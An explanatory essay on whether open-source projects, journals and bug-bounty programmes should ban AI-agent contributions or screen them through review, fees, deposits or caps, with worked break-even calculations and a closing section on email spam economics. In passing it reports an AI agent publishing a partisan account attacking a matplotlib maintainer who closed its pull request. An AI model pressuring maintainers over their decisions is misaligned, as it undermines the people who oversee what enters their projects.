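# Blanket bans versus costly screening of AI agent contributions to shared projects

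## Why review became the scarce resource

Open-source software projects, encyclopedias, preprint servers and scholarly journals accept work from strangers. Someone in the project, often a volunteer, reads each submission and decides whether to keep it. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, have made submissions much easier to produce, but reading one carefully still takes a person's time. An agent contribution is a submission produced mainly by an AI agent, whether a person or the agent itself sends it. Communities that receive many of these can either refuse them all or do the work of screening them.

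Proposing code changes with an AI agent can take less time than reviewing them. In January 2026 Stephen Toub, an engineer at Microsoft, used his phone on a cross-country flight to give tasks to GitHub's Copilot coding agent. The trip produced nine pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. In one, the agent wrote 306 lines of intricate code to speed up text-pattern matching in .NET, Microsoft's programming platform. Toub estimated that changes this complex each need at least 30 to 60 minutes of careful review, so a few hours of intermittent typing had created 5 to 9 hours of work for his colleagues. A week later, three of the nine pull requests were still open.

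In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani estimates that an agent writes a thousand lines of code in less time than he needs to read a paragraph. This is an engineer's impression rather than a measurement, but the exact speed matters little because nobody has to wait while the agent works. GitHub, which sells the agent that Toub used, likewise says in *The cost of saying yes has changed* that code has become easier to produce but no easier to understand, review or own.

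The gap varies from change to change. On another occasion the agent traced an obscure bug that Toub thought might have taken him hours, perhaps a day. The fix was one line long and he checked it in five minutes. Review is quick when a correct fix is easy to recognise. Toub had also picked the bug from the project's list of open issues, choosing one he expected the agent to manage, and his team eventually merged seven of the nine pull requests from the flight. By contrast, a reviewer who opens a stranger's pull request must work out whether the project wants the change as well as whether it is correct.

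### Effort as a filter

Before agents, writing a plausible patch took hours of work and some knowledge of the project. Many attempts were therefore abandoned before submission, as Robles and German (2026) point out in *You can contribute if you*, and these took up no reviewer time. The effort behind a submitted patch suggested that it might be good enough to accept. It also suggested that a newcomer with a weak patch might be worth teaching, since some newcomers go on to become maintainers, the people who run a project and decide what enters it. The developers of Ghostty, a terminal program, say that agents have removed this "natural effort-based backpressure".

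The economist Michael Spence gave the general theory in 1973, using education as his example. An employer cannot see how able an applicant is but can see a degree. If able people find a degree easier to earn, a wage premium can be large enough to make the effort worthwhile for them but too small to tempt anyone else. Employers can then infer ability from the degree, even if the course taught nothing useful. A signal, in this sense, is an action that reveals the sender's quality because it is easier for good senders than for bad ones.

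The same reasoning applies to patches. Suppose that an accepted patch is worth five hours of effort to any contributor, and that a skilled contributor can write a convincing one in two hours while an unskilled one needs ten. Only the skilled contributor submits one, so a reviewer who receives a convincing patch can infer that its author is skilled. If both contributors have an agent that produces a convincing patch in five minutes, both submit, and the reviewer can no longer make that inference.

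Stafford's *When trusted signals collapse* borrows from evolutionary theory the condition that a reliable signal must take more effort to fake than to produce honestly. This condition is necessary but not quite sufficient. If the agent had cut the two contributors' times to twelve minutes and one hour, the unskilled one would still need five times as long, but both would submit because the reward would outweigh even an hour's work. A signal separates good senders from bad ones only if the reward outweighs the effort for the good senders but not for the bad ones.

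Spence's applicants move first, by choosing to study. In 1976, Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz described screening, in which the uninformed side moves first and sets terms that lead people to sort themselves. In their insurance example, an insurer who cannot tell careful drivers from reckless ones can offer full cover at a high price and a cheaper policy that leaves part of every loss with the driver. Careful drivers expect few accidents and take the cheaper policy, while reckless drivers pay for full cover. A journal or software project could similarly charge a $20 deposit and return it on acceptance. A sender whose work is accepted nine times in ten would lose $2 per submission on average, and one whose work is accepted one time in ten would lose $18. An agent that writes well reduces the second sender's loss only if it also makes the work acceptable.

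### Evidence that AI weakens written signals

Economists have measured the loss of information in hiring and investment, where people have long used writing to judge strangers. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026) reports experiments run in 2023 with 343 senders and 801 evaluators. The senders wrote cover letters for jobs in data science or consulting, or pitches for new businesses in retail or education. Each wrote for one field where they had experience and one where they had none, first alone and then with the option of rewriting with ChatGPT. Evaluators who had hired or invested in the field each read eight pitches and estimated the probability that the writer was an expert. The researchers told them which pitches had ChatGPT's help.

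When writers used ChatGPT, evaluators' screening errors rose by 4 to 9%. The increase appears in the logarithm of the squared error and in the evaluators' uncertainty, but the average squared error rose only from 0.30 to 0.31, a difference that chance could explain. Evaluators rated the assisted pitches slightly higher, and their ratings varied less from one pitch to the next. They put the average chance of expertise at 45% with or without ChatGPT, but they had more trouble telling which writers were experts when ChatGPT was used. They also offered about $2 more per pitch, on a base of $37, for outside evidence such as a background check.

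In the paper's model, AI can either increase or reduce evaluators' errors. The quality of a pitch is the sum of the sender's effort, the sender's expertise, the boost from AI and random noise. An evaluator's average squared error in estimating expertise is (1 − ρ²)σ², where σ² is the variance of expertise among senders and ρ is the correlation between expertise and the quality of the pitch. AI increases errors when it weakens that correlation, for example by lifting novices to the level of experts. If it helps experts much more than novices, the correlation strengthens and errors fall.

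In the experiment, ChatGPT helped non-experts more than experts among senders from English-speaking countries, and squared errors on the logarithmic scale rose by roughly a fifth. Among senders from other countries, it helped experts more, and these errors fell by about a sixth. The paper suggests that people who know a field's English vocabulary can steer the tool better even when their general English is weak. The evaluators' uncertainty did not clearly fall for this second group, so the improvement appears clearly in only one of the two measures. Still, it is a reason to doubt that AI help always makes a submission less informative.

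Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, analysed 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 small coding jobs on Freelancer.com between 2021 and mid-2024, using a language model to score how closely each application fitted the job. Before ChatGPT, applicants spent an average of a minute and a half on each application, and even that little effort was informative. A one-standard-deviation rise in the score improved an applicant's chances as much as a $26 cut in price. By 2024 that effect had fallen to the equivalent of about $15, and the score no longer predicted whether the person hired would complete the job. When applicants used the site's own AI writing tool, the applications they spent longer on tended to score lower.

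In the same data, applications per job rose from 29 to 63, while the number that employers seriously considered rose only from about 12 to about 17.

To isolate the effect of losing the signal, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the earlier market and removed written applications from it. In the simulation, employers hire workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. These are simulated results, not observed changes in hiring. The overall loss is small, about 1% of the market's total surplus, partly because employers who end up with weaker workers pay lower wages. Volunteer reviewers in an open-source project don't pay contributors, so they couldn't offset weaker contributions this way.

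*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) compares the same site before and after it launched its writing tool in April 2023. The correlation between a tailored cover letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52%, while the correlation between replies and the worker's reputation score rose by 22%. The study found no change in overall hiring, completed jobs or wages over the following months. Employers seem to have relied more on track records, which AI cannot easily imitate. That may protect employers, but it makes entry harder for people with no record yet. Shared projects depend on such people for their future reviewers.

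These results should be applied to code or encyclopedia articles with some caution. Unlike a cover letter, which is only evidence about a worker, a pull request contains the work itself, and a reviewer can run it. The loss of the signal therefore does most damage when a reviewer is deciding whether to spend any time on a submission. Reviewers of shared projects are also not reliably told which submissions had help from AI, as the evaluators in the experiment were.

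### Reviewing time as a commons

A commons is a resource that many people use and add to, such as an open-source project's code or the limited reviewing time that keeps the code in order. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin used the example of a pasture open to all to explain how a commons can be ruined. A herder who adds an animal keeps the whole gain, while all the herders share the damage from overgrazing. Each herder has a reason to add another animal, so together they ruin the pasture.

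Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026), in *AI Slop and the Software Commons*, apply this to review. A contributor who spends five minutes instructing an agent gains a line on a public record of activity, while someone else spends an hour reviewing the result. In online discussions they had studied earlier, one team reported 30 pull requests a day among six reviewers. At half an hour per pull request, each reviewer would spend two and a half hours a day on review.

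Good submissions can overwhelm reviewers too. On the security mailing list of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, different people ran the same AI tools and reported the same bugs. Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel's development, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable". Even if every report were accurate, those that repeated an earlier one would still waste the readers' time.

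The comparison with a pasture is limited because animals eat the grass whether or not anyone agrees, while a maintainer can close a pull request unread. Overuse therefore results partly from the community's own rules about what it promises to read, so the work of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom is more helpful here than Hardin's. *Governing the Commons* (1990) documents communities that kept shared resources in good condition through rules they made and enforced themselves, without relying only on private ownership or control from above. Their common features included clear boundaries, monitoring, and penalties that grew with repeated offences.

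Baltes and colleagues turn these features into proposals for software. Contributors would have to show how they tested a change before anyone reviewed it, and maintainers would limit the number of open pull requests for people who repeatedly broke the rules. The same requirements would apply whether or not a contributor used AI. Ostrom's findings do not settle whether rules should treat AI use this way, since a community that excludes agents has also drawn a clear boundary. That boundary is difficult to monitor, however, because a reviewer can see whether a test is missing but usually cannot tell whether a person or an agent wrote the code.

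### Two responses and their mixtures

A blanket ban refuses all agent contributions whatever their quality, so reviewers need not assess them. In *Two Hours of War*, the AI agent crabby-rathbun (2026) gave a partisan account of one such refusal by a maintainer of matplotlib, a plotting library. The agent had proposed a change to three files and reported that it cut an operation's running time by 36%. The maintainer closed the request because the task was "intended for human contributors" and, by the agent's account, did no technical review. This saved reviewing time, but the project lost whatever benefit the change would have brought.

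Bans have another drawback when they give people a reason to pass off agent contributions as human work. Reviewers who try to catch these submissions will sometimes mistake a person's own work for AI output.

Costly screening covers any method of sorting good submissions from bad that requires the reviewer or the sender to give something up. The simplest is case-by-case review, in which the community puts in the effort to judge each submission on its merits. Other methods impose an entry cost, meaning money, effort, time or reputation that a sender must give up to submit. Fees and deposits do this directly. A submission cap limits how many submissions one sender may make or have open at once, so each submission uses up one of a limited number of places. Under vouching, a newcomer may submit only after a trusted member has approved them, so that member's reputation is at stake as well. Whether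 full review is worthwhile depends largely on whether the good share, the fraction of a stream of submissions that are worth accepting, exceeds the break-even share, at which the value of reviewing the stream equals the value of the resources it uses.

Many policies combine a ban with some form of screening. Robles and German examined the rules of 209 open-source projects and classed 42 as prohibiting AI. The projects came from a survey of popular repositories and a list compiled by volunteers, so these figures do not show how common bans are across open source. Robles and German also found that some projects, such as Ghostty, hold outsiders to strict rules but let trusted maintainers use AI as they see fit. LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers, allows AI except on the simple tasks it sets aside for beginners to learn on. NumPy and several other scientific libraries accept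 code written with AI if the contributor discloses it, but forbid AI-written bug reports. Tests can expose faulty code, but someone has to spend time trying to reproduce a reported bug before finding out that it does not exist.

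## A rule for choosing between a ban and review, with numbers

A community can compare a ban with review by measuring both the time a ban saves and the good work it loses in reviewer hours. The figures here are invented for illustration. Suppose a good submission is worth 20 hours to the community, roughly the time a member would have spent on the same work, and a bad one that gets in takes 10 hours to find and undo. A review takes one hour, and reviewers accept 90% of good submissions and 10% of bad ones.

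### The break-even share

Let p stand for the good share of a stream. A good submission yields 18 hours on average (90% of 20) and a bad one costs 1 hour on average (10% of 10). Either way the review takes an hour, so the average value of reviewing one submission is

18p − (1 − p) − 1 = 19p − 2.

This is zero when p = 2/19, so the break-even share is about 10.5%. If 100 submissions arrive and 5% are good, reviewing them all loses 105 hours. If 15% are good, it gains 85 hours. A ban that everyone obeys yields 0 in both cases, so it is better than review at 5% and worse at 15%. The break-even share is low because a good submission yields 17 hours after subtracting its review time, which is enough to offset the time spent reviewing eight bad ones.

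In general, the break-even share is the time a review takes plus the expected harm from a bad submission, divided by the expected gain from a good submission plus that same harm. The share rises when good submissions save less time or bad ones do more harm. If a good submission saved only 5 hours, as a small tidy-up might, 36% of submissions would have to be good for review to break even. If instead a bad submission that got in did 200 hours of harm, as a security flaw could, 55% would have to be good.

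Robles and German, who also treat review as an investment, add two returns that the 20-hour figure doesn't include: protecting the project's design and gaining long-term contributors. Of the 42 projects in their sample that prohibit AI, 34 cite the burden on maintainers and 33 cite code quality, and both reasons fit the formula. Copyright, which 24 projects cite, fits less well because good contributions also carry that risk. If every accepted agent contribution brought an expected 5 hours of legal trouble, the break-even share would rise to 16.7%. Eight projects object on ethical grounds, such as the labour and energy behind AI models, and saving maintainers more hours would not resolve those objections.

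A community can review some submissions and reject the rest without review. Suppose that 10 of 100 submissions are good and that reviewing all of them loses 10 hours. Suppose also that 20 of the 100 have a clear purpose and a test that anyone can run, and that 7 of those 20 are good. Reviewing only those 20 gains 93 hours, which is better than either a ban or full review. The gain is still 88 hours if a reviewer spends three minutes on each of the 100 submissions to find the 20.

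Many reviewers already say they work this way. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries for *Who Pays the Review Cost?*. Respondents did not consider AI authorship a sufficient reason to refuse a pull request. They wanted a limited scope, evidence of testing, a contributor who answers questions and someone who will maintain the code after it is merged. What reviewers say in a survey may differ from what they do when they are busy. Some of these cues will also become less useful as agents learn to supply them.

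### When reviewers are already busy

The calculation so far counts an hour of review as one hour lost, but a busy reviewer gives up other work to do it. If that hour would have produced 2 hours' worth of value elsewhere, the value of a review falls to 19p − 3 and the break-even share rises to 3/19, or 15.8%. Reviewing the 15% stream then loses 15 hours instead of gaining 85.

Often the alternative to reviewing an agent contribution is reviewing another submission. Suppose a project has a backlog of human contributions, 30% of them good, with the same stakes as before. An hour spent reviewing them returns 19 × 0.3 − 1 = 4.7 hours of value. Using 4.7 instead of 2 raises the break-even share for agent contributions to 30%. So when a project has a backlog, an agent contribution is worth an hour of review only if it is at least as likely to be good as the human contributions it would delay.

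Delays can grow very quickly as reviewers get busier. In the simplest textbook queue, the average time from submission to decision equals the review time divided by the fraction of the reviewer's time that is free. If the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, a decision takes on average five times as long as the review itself, and at 95% it takes twenty times as long. UC Davis' *Fighting Fire with Fire*, a summary of a model of peer review, calls this a "capacity cliff", where a small increase in load near the limit can cause long delays, thinner reviews or both. A community close to that limit should therefore value an hour of review well above 1, even if its reviewers kept up last year.

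Adding review capacity encourages more submissions, which offsets some of the benefit. *Information Congestion* (Anderson and de Palma, 2008) models unsolicited advertising and treats the recipient's attention as a commons. A firm sends a message if its profit from being read, multiplied by the chance of being read, covers the cost of sending. When recipients read more, that chance rises and more firms send. Raising the cost of sending can improve the average message, so recipients may choose to read more of them. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) applies similar reasoning to journals that use AI to screen papers. The screening shortens review only if it frees more human time than the additional submissions take up. Mediocre papers are a particular problem because a check for technical errors does not remove them.

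### When some senders conceal

A ban yields 0 only if everyone obeys it. Suppose that 80% of good senders and 30% of bad ones obey, while the rest pass their work off as human. Reviewers cannot skip these submissions without also skipping human work, so they read them. In the stream where 15% of submissions are good, the ban removes 12 of the 15 good submissions but only 25.5 of the 85 bad ones. Of the submissions that remain, 4.8% are good, and reviewing them loses 68 hours.

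In the 5% stream the loss is 116 hours, which is 11 hours worse than with no ban and reviewing everything. The submissions the ban kept out were 12.3% good, above the break-even share, so on average they were worth reading.

If reviewers can recognise four in five concealed submissions without spending any time on them, they read only the remaining fifth. The losses then fall to about 14 hours in the 15% stream and 23 in the 5% stream. The table gives the results in hours per 100 agent contributions. Its last two columns repeat the calculation for reviewers whose time is worth twice as much elsewhere.

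| Policy | 5% good, hour worth 1 | 15% good, hour worth 1 | 5% good, hour worth 2 | 15% good, hour worth 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Review everything | −105 | +85 | −205 | −15 |
| Ban, everyone obeys | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ban, some conceal, none recognised | −116 | −68 | −184 | −131 |
| Ban, some conceal, four in five recognised | −23 | −14 | −37 | −26 |

When an hour is worth 2, even an unenforceable ban does better than full review in the 5% stream, because it shortens the queue. In the 15% stream, a ban does better than open review only if reviewers recognise nearly nine in ten concealed submissions.

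These losses depend heavily on who obeys the ban. If half of the good senders and half of the bad ones obeyed, the concealed pool from the 15% stream would still be 15% good, and reviewing it would gain 42.5 hours. If the original rates were reversed, with 30% of good senders and 80% of bad ones obeying, the gain would be 144.5 hours, more than from reviewing everything, because the ban would screen out a larger share of bad senders than good ones.

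A ban could keep out either the better or the worse AI contributions, because it sorts contributors by their willingness to follow the rule, which need not match the quality of their work. Skilled contributors often have a reputation to protect and can do the work by hand, which makes them more likely to obey. But an automated account that announces itself is easy to turn away, while an expert who has checked every line of an agent's patch may see little wrong with not disclosing the agent's role.

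A community could instead give senders a reason to disclose AI use. *AI and Publication Commons*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, models a journal that cannot detect AI use and offers a separate review track for AI-assisted papers. If authors value the two tracks differently, and some prefer a less exact review, those who used AI choose the AI track voluntarily. In the model, this recovers much of the journal's lost quality. If the journal can observe AI use, it can do better by charging for submission and for AI use, and by paying reviewers.

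A ban can also apply to only part of a community. In Anderson and de Palma's model, a register that lets each person opt out of sales calls does better than banning the calls, since people who don't mind them can still receive the useful ones. But too many people opt out, because they have no reason to consider what sellers lose. Maintainers of different parts of a large project could decide for themselves whether to accept agent contributions. The comparison is imperfect because a maintainer's choice affects everyone who uses the code, while refusing a sales call mainly affects the person called and the seller.

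### False positives

Suppose the community also receives 100 human submissions, half of them good. Reviewing one is worth 19 × 0.5 − 2 = 7.5 hours on average. At a false-positive rate of 10%, reviewers mistake ten of them for AI output, and the community loses 75 hours. With an hour worth 1, recognising four in five concealed submissions saves about 54 hours in the 15% stream, so the community would do better not to try to recognise them. In the 5% stream, it saves about 93 hours and leaves the community 18 hours ahead.

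The tolerable error rate therefore depends on how much human work arrives and how good it is. The rate is about 7% for the 15% stream, and doubling the number of human submissions would halve it. This calculation also leaves out contributors who stop submitting after a false accusation.

Appeals can limit the damage. Mu (2024), in *Hidden Actions and Hidden Information in Peer Review*, models journals that see only an imperfect sign of a paper's quality, and finds that letting authors challenge an initial rejection brings the outcome closer to the ideal. The model covers mistaken judgements of quality, not of authorship. A person accused of using AI may be able to show drafts or explain the work in detail, but checking that evidence takes up more of the time the ban was meant to save.

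### Entry costs that sort senders

*Information Overload in a Network of Targeted Communication* (Van Zandt, 2004) explains that an entry cost shifts screening from receivers to senders, who know what they are sending. Suppose acceptance is worth R to the sender and the community charges a nonrefundable fee. If good senders are accepted 90% of the time and bad ones 10%, their expected gains before the fee are 0.9R and 0.1R. Any fee between 0.1R and 0.9R deters bad senders and keeps good ones. If R is $50, the fee can be between $5 and $45.

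A deposit that the community returns on acceptance works over a wider range of amounts than a fee. A good sender gains R nine times in ten and loses the deposit once in ten, so submitting is worthwhile if the deposit is below 9R. A bad sender faces the reverse odds, so submitting loses money on average if the deposit is above R/9. With R at $50, any deposit between about $5.56 and $450 deters bad senders but not good ones. The lowest deposit that works costs good senders about 56 cents per submission on average, compared with $5 for the lowest fee that works.

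If either instrument worked perfectly, only good submissions would arrive. Reviewers would gain 17 hours on each one, for a total of 85 hours from the 5% stream and 255 from the 15% stream. Both totals are far more than any policy in the table yields when an hour is worth 1.

If the community collected a fee only on acceptance, a bad sender would risk nothing and would submit whenever R exceeded the fee. *The Price of Submission* (Fourie, 2026) makes this point about journals and adds that waiting for a decision also burdens authors. A journal that takes a year to answer can therefore hold back submissions with a smaller fee than a fast journal would need.

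Projects can also screen contributors by requiring extra work, but this is a poor choice if reviewers have to read the result. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) models an editor who cannot see how good researchers are and separates them by asking stronger ones for more ambitious papers. As AI makes papers easier to produce, the editor must ask for increasingly ambitious ones to keep weaker researchers from imitating stronger ones, and someone must check all of it. Eventually the checking would take more time than any finite supply of reviewers could provide, so the editor has to treat good and weak work more alike. The average hour of review then achieves less, and reviewers who care about what they achieve offer fewer hours.

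In Achim's example with two kinds of researcher, once papers are easy enough to produce, submission fees that vary with a paper's ambition restore the outcome the editor would choose if quality were visible. In software, requiring a long written justification has the defect Achim describes, because a maintainer has to read it. Automated tests and deposits avoid this defect.

Some people whose work is good will also stay away. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) models this for programmes in which a software vendor pays outsiders to report security flaws. Researchers and attackers race to find the same flaws. Many platforms that run these programmes have responded to low-quality AI reports with deposits, caps and demands for working demonstrations. These rules burden researchers but not attackers.

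In the model's base case, a higher entry cost cuts the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. If reading reports were no burden, this would leave the vendor worse off, because attackers would find more flaws first. As the burden grows, the saving on reading offsets more of that loss, and the vendor breaks even when the burden reaches 0.211, in units defined only within the model.

Oyama and colleagues also find a threshold, but in their bug-bounty model greater harm weakens the case for barriers, because the harm comes from good reports that nobody makes. In the reviewer-hours illustration, greater harm strengthens the case for a ban, because it comes from bad work that gets in. When the harm from a breach in the bug-bounty model triples, from 10 to 30, the burden at which barriers become worthwhile rises from 0.118 to 0.211. Maintainers who worry about both bad patches and unreported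 flaws may therefore want different rules for patches and for security reports.

The model includes no worthless reports, as its authors acknowledge, so it omits the main benefit of barriers, which is deterring such reports. It therefore overstates the case against barriers, but it does show how a platform could easily misjudge their effect. The researchers who remain face fewer rivals, and each one's chance of being first to find a flaw rises from 1.7% to 2.3%. A platform that tracked only individual success would see an improvement even though attackers were finding more of the flaws.

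Oyama and colleagues conclude that a filter that removed only worthless reports would beat any general barrier, provided it rarely rejected genuine ones. Cantina, one of the platforms they describe, tries to target its deposit this way, keeping the money when a report is spam or low-effort AI work and returning it when a report is honest but wrong. This is kinder to careful beginners, but Cantina has to judge the sender's effort as well as the report.

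In the base case, a vendor that can freely adjust its bounty never gains from the barrier, because a smaller bounty also reduces the number of researchers. Similarly, under the fee formula, a bad sender stays away when the cost of submitting exceeds 0.1R, so a community can deter bad senders by raising the cost or lowering R.

### When senders misjudge their work or differ in wealth

The fee calculation assumes that bad senders know their chances are poor, but authors often don't. Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, cites a survey at a large computer science conference where the median prediction of acceptance was 70% and the actual rate was about 25%. If bad senders in the illustration put their chances at 70%, only a fee above 0.7R or a deposit above about 2.3R would stop them. This narrows both ranges but eliminates neither. Some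 senders might also judge their chances more accurately after repeated losses.

Under a cap of two submissions, an author needs to know only which two papers are best, not how likely each is to succeed. Authors seem to be good at this. At a leading machine-learning conference, their rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than the reviewers' scores did. In Lawford's model, with quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two best of four drafts average 0.70 and the two best of ten average 0.86. Extra drafts made with AI cannot worsen an author's selection, because the author can leave them out.

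Under a fee, by contrast, differences in wealth affect who submits. Suppose acceptance is worth more money to bad senders than to good ones, because bad senders are richer or have more to gain. The lowest fee that deters bad senders is a tenth of what acceptance is worth to them, and the highest fee good senders will pay is nine tenths of what it is worth to them. If acceptance is worth nine times as much to bad senders as to good ones, no fee separates the two groups. A deposit can separate them for differences of up to 81-fold. This is a large advantage in theory, but Fourie points out that a later refund does not help someone who lacks the cash today.

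Lawford compares fees and caps that produce the same number of submissions. If all authors respond to a fee in the same way, the fee does better because it lets someone with an unusually strong set of papers submit more of them. If their responses differ, the cap can do better. In the simplest case, with ten drafts per author and a cap of two, the cap does better once the standard deviation of sensitivity to the fee exceeds about 15% of the average. By the same formulas, if authors have eight drafts each and half the authors find any fee twice as burdensome as the other half do, the more burdened half submits nothing under the fee.

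Someone with ten accounts can get around a cap because each account has its own allowance. Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2006), in *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication*, make the same objection to lists of blocked senders, since a blocked sender can take a new identity when identities cost almost nothing. Fees and deposits are less vulnerable because the sender pays for each submission under any name. A community that prefers caps therefore has to make accounts hard to get, for example through vouching, which adds a hurdle for genuine newcomers.

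The results so far also include only one community's hours. Authors who are rejected or deterred usually submit to another journal, so in Fourie's model a fee reduces total reviewing across all journals only if some authors give up, try fewer journals or choose journals that use fewer reviewers. A ban on agent contributions in one software project could likewise send them to other projects.

### When reviewing and the good share change

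Reviewers can become less accurate, particularly if they also rely on AI. If they accept only 70% of good submissions and let through 30% of bad ones, the break-even share rises to 23.5%, and the range of fees that separates senders narrows to between 0.3R and 0.7R.

*Buying the Right to Monitor* (Hakobyan, 2026) models how this could happen at a journal. Once AI can write a plausible report, people who would have declined to review accept and let the AI do it, so the journal has more reviewers but less real evaluation. In the model, the editor should look for AI-written reports and accept a larger share of papers, because a stricter standard would mainly encourage authors to polish their writing. This advice depends on the assumption that polish doesn't improve a paper's real quality.

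AI could also make honest review faster. If a review took half an hour with no loss of accuracy, the break-even share would fall to 7.9%. But that accuracy is hard to guarantee. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) points out that papers written with the same AI share its errors, and in its model, AI reviewers that favour agreement remove the evidence that would have corrected those errors. A reviewing tool built on the model that wrote the submission may miss that model's mistakes.

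The good share changes as models improve. If it rises from 5% to 15%, a ban that used to save 105 hours would instead forgo 85. The share could also fall, even as models improve, if cheaper agents lead more people to submit unwanted changes.

A community with a ban will find it hard to notice either change, because the only agent contributions it still sees are the concealed ones. With the obedience rates above, if 15% of agent contributions would be good without a ban, only 4.8% of the concealed ones are good. Maintainers who judged agents by the submissions they caught would conclude that the ban was right.

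Acceptance rates can mislead in the opposite direction. Reviewers who accept 90% of good submissions and 10% of bad ones will accept 14% of a stream that is only 5% good. At the break-even share of good submissions they accept 18.4%, so that is the figure to compare with a project's recorded acceptance rate.

Baltes and colleagues ask projects that adopt new contribution rules to measure review effort, rework and later defects before and after the change. These records would supply most of the numbers the rule needs. To estimate the good share, a project with a ban could openly invite a random sample of agent contributions and review them in full. A small sample will not settle a close case, though. If reviewers accepted 22 of 100, the true good share could plausibly be from about 6% to 26%.

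## Email spam: block lists, filters and proposals to charge senders

Email is the longest-running test of the choice between refusing senders and judging what they send. Anyone who knows an email address can write to it at almost no cost, but the recipient has to spend time reading or deleting the message. Over three decades, mail providers have blocked whole ranges of senders and built software to filter messages one by one, while researchers have proposed ways to charge senders.

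### Why spam pays

*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured how many spam messages it takes to make a sale. The researchers infiltrated Storm, a botnet, which is a network of computers that criminals control without the owners' knowledge. Storm's operators sent instructions to these computers through intermediate machines. The researchers ran eight of the intermediate machines and changed the links in the spam that passed through them. The new links led to their own copy of the advertised online pharmacy, which recorded attempts to buy but collected no payment details.

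Over 26 days the Storm botnet tried to deliver 347.6 million pharmacy messages. Mail servers accepted about 24% of them, the site received 10,522 visits, and 28 visitors tried to buy something. Their purchases would have brought in $2,731.88, or about $7.90 per million messages, with one sale per 12.4 million messages. Paying someone else to send the messages at the going rate of just under $80 per million would have cost about ten times the revenue. Because the messages kept going out anyway, Kanich and colleagues suspect that Storm's operators also ran the pharmacy campaign and paid no such fee. They estimate that the whole campaign could have earned about $3.5 million a year. They warn against applying these figures to other campaigns because the figures are based on only 28 sales.

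Rao and Reiley (2012) estimate in *The Economics of Spam* that spammers and the merchants they advertise took in about $200 million a year worldwide, while spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion. Spam therefore cost other people about $100 for each dollar of revenue, and the ratio would be higher if the cost estimate covered the whole world. The cost would have been much higher if firms had not invested in anti-spam technology.

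The thin margins suggest that a tiny charge could stop a campaign like Storm's. At a thousandth of a cent per message, the pharmacy mailing would have cost $3,476 to send, more than it earned. Someone who sends 60 messages a day would pay only about 22 cents a year.

### Refusing mail by address

Blocking mail by its origin is the closest email equivalent of a blanket ban. Every machine that sends mail has a numeric internet address, and organisations such as Spamhaus publish lists of addresses that have sent spam. Some lists cover whole ranges, such as home broadband connections that have no reason to deliver mail directly. A mail server checks each incoming connection against these lists and can refuse it before receiving the message, so nobody has to read the message.

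A server that uses a block list refuses legitimate mail from the listed addresses along with the spam. In December 2004 the American provider Verizon began refusing mail from large ranges of European addresses, and it later settled a lawsuit by customers who had lost messages. Servers may also reject a person's ordinary mail because their computer has a virus.

Kanich and colleagues tracked one block list that held 4 to 6 million addresses at a time. They compared the share of a machine's spam that each of 10,879 mail domains accepted before and after the machine was listed. Most domains accepted a smaller share afterwards. The list may not account for the whole drop, because filters could have learned to recognise the campaign in the meantime. Listing made no difference at some domains, and many small ones seemed to have no effective protection.

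Block lists also gave spammers a reason to hide. Once servers refused mail from addresses known for spam, spammers began to send it through other people's computers, which had clean records. Kanich and colleagues say this pressure drove the creation of large botnets. Sending spam through a botnet resembles a concealed submission of an AI agent's work to a shared project, because both hide the true source.

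### Judging each message

Statistical filters estimate the probability that a message is spam from the words in it. Suppose that 65% of incoming mail is spam, and that the word "pharmacy" appears in 20% of spam but only 0.5% of legitimate mail. Of 10,000 messages, 6,500 are spam and 1,300 of those contain the word. Of the 3,500 legitimate messages, 17.5 contain it on average. A message with the word is therefore spam with probability

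1,300 / (1,300 + 17.5) = 98.7%.

This is Bayes' rule, which revises an initial probability based on evidence. Filters usually apply it to odds. The initial odds of spam are 65 to 35, and the word is 40 times as common in spam, so the odds rise to about 74 to 1. Each further word multiplies the odds again, assuming that words occur independently of each other within each kind of mail. Suppose the message also names the recipient's employer, which appears in 10% of legitimate mail and 0.1% of spam. The odds fall by a factor of 100, and the probability of spam drops to 43%.

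The probability of spam at which a filter should block a message depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If losing a legitimate message is 99 times as bad as receiving a spam message, the filter should block only when the probability of spam exceeds 99%, and the word "pharmacy" alone would not make it that high. Most providers reduce the harm of misclassifying a legitimate message by moving suspected spam to a junk folder, where the recipient can still find it.

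Spammers responded by varying their wording. Loder and colleagues cite an estimate that misspellings, spacing and substituted characters give more than 6 × 10²⁰ ways to write "Viagra". They also cite reports that spammers adapted to new filters in as little as two hours. Storm's software used templates and word lists to assemble a different message for each recipient.

Filters at the large email providers stopped nearly all of the Storm botnet's pharmacy spam. Kanich and colleagues added test accounts to the botnet's mailing lists and found that about one message in 15,000 reached the inbox at Gmail and none did at Hotmail. A commercial filter at the researchers' own department let through about one in 760. These results cover one campaign over a few weeks, so they do not show which filter works best in general.

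Loder and colleagues' model shows that a filter also acts as a charge on spammers, because they pay to send messages that never arrive. At $80 per million, sending one message costs 0.008 cents. If only one in 15,000 reaches an inbox, each arrival costs about $1.20. The filter imposes this cost without collecting any money, and mainly on people whose messages look like spam. The drawback is that spammers who still profit send more messages to reach the same number of readers.

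### Postage in computing time

*Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (Dwork and Naor, 1992) proposes that senders spend computing time, rather than money, on each message. The sender's computer must solve a puzzle made from the message, the recipient's address and the time. The recipient's computer discards the message if the answer is wrong or missing. The puzzle must be moderately hard to solve but easy to check, and solving many puzzles together must not reduce the work needed for each one.

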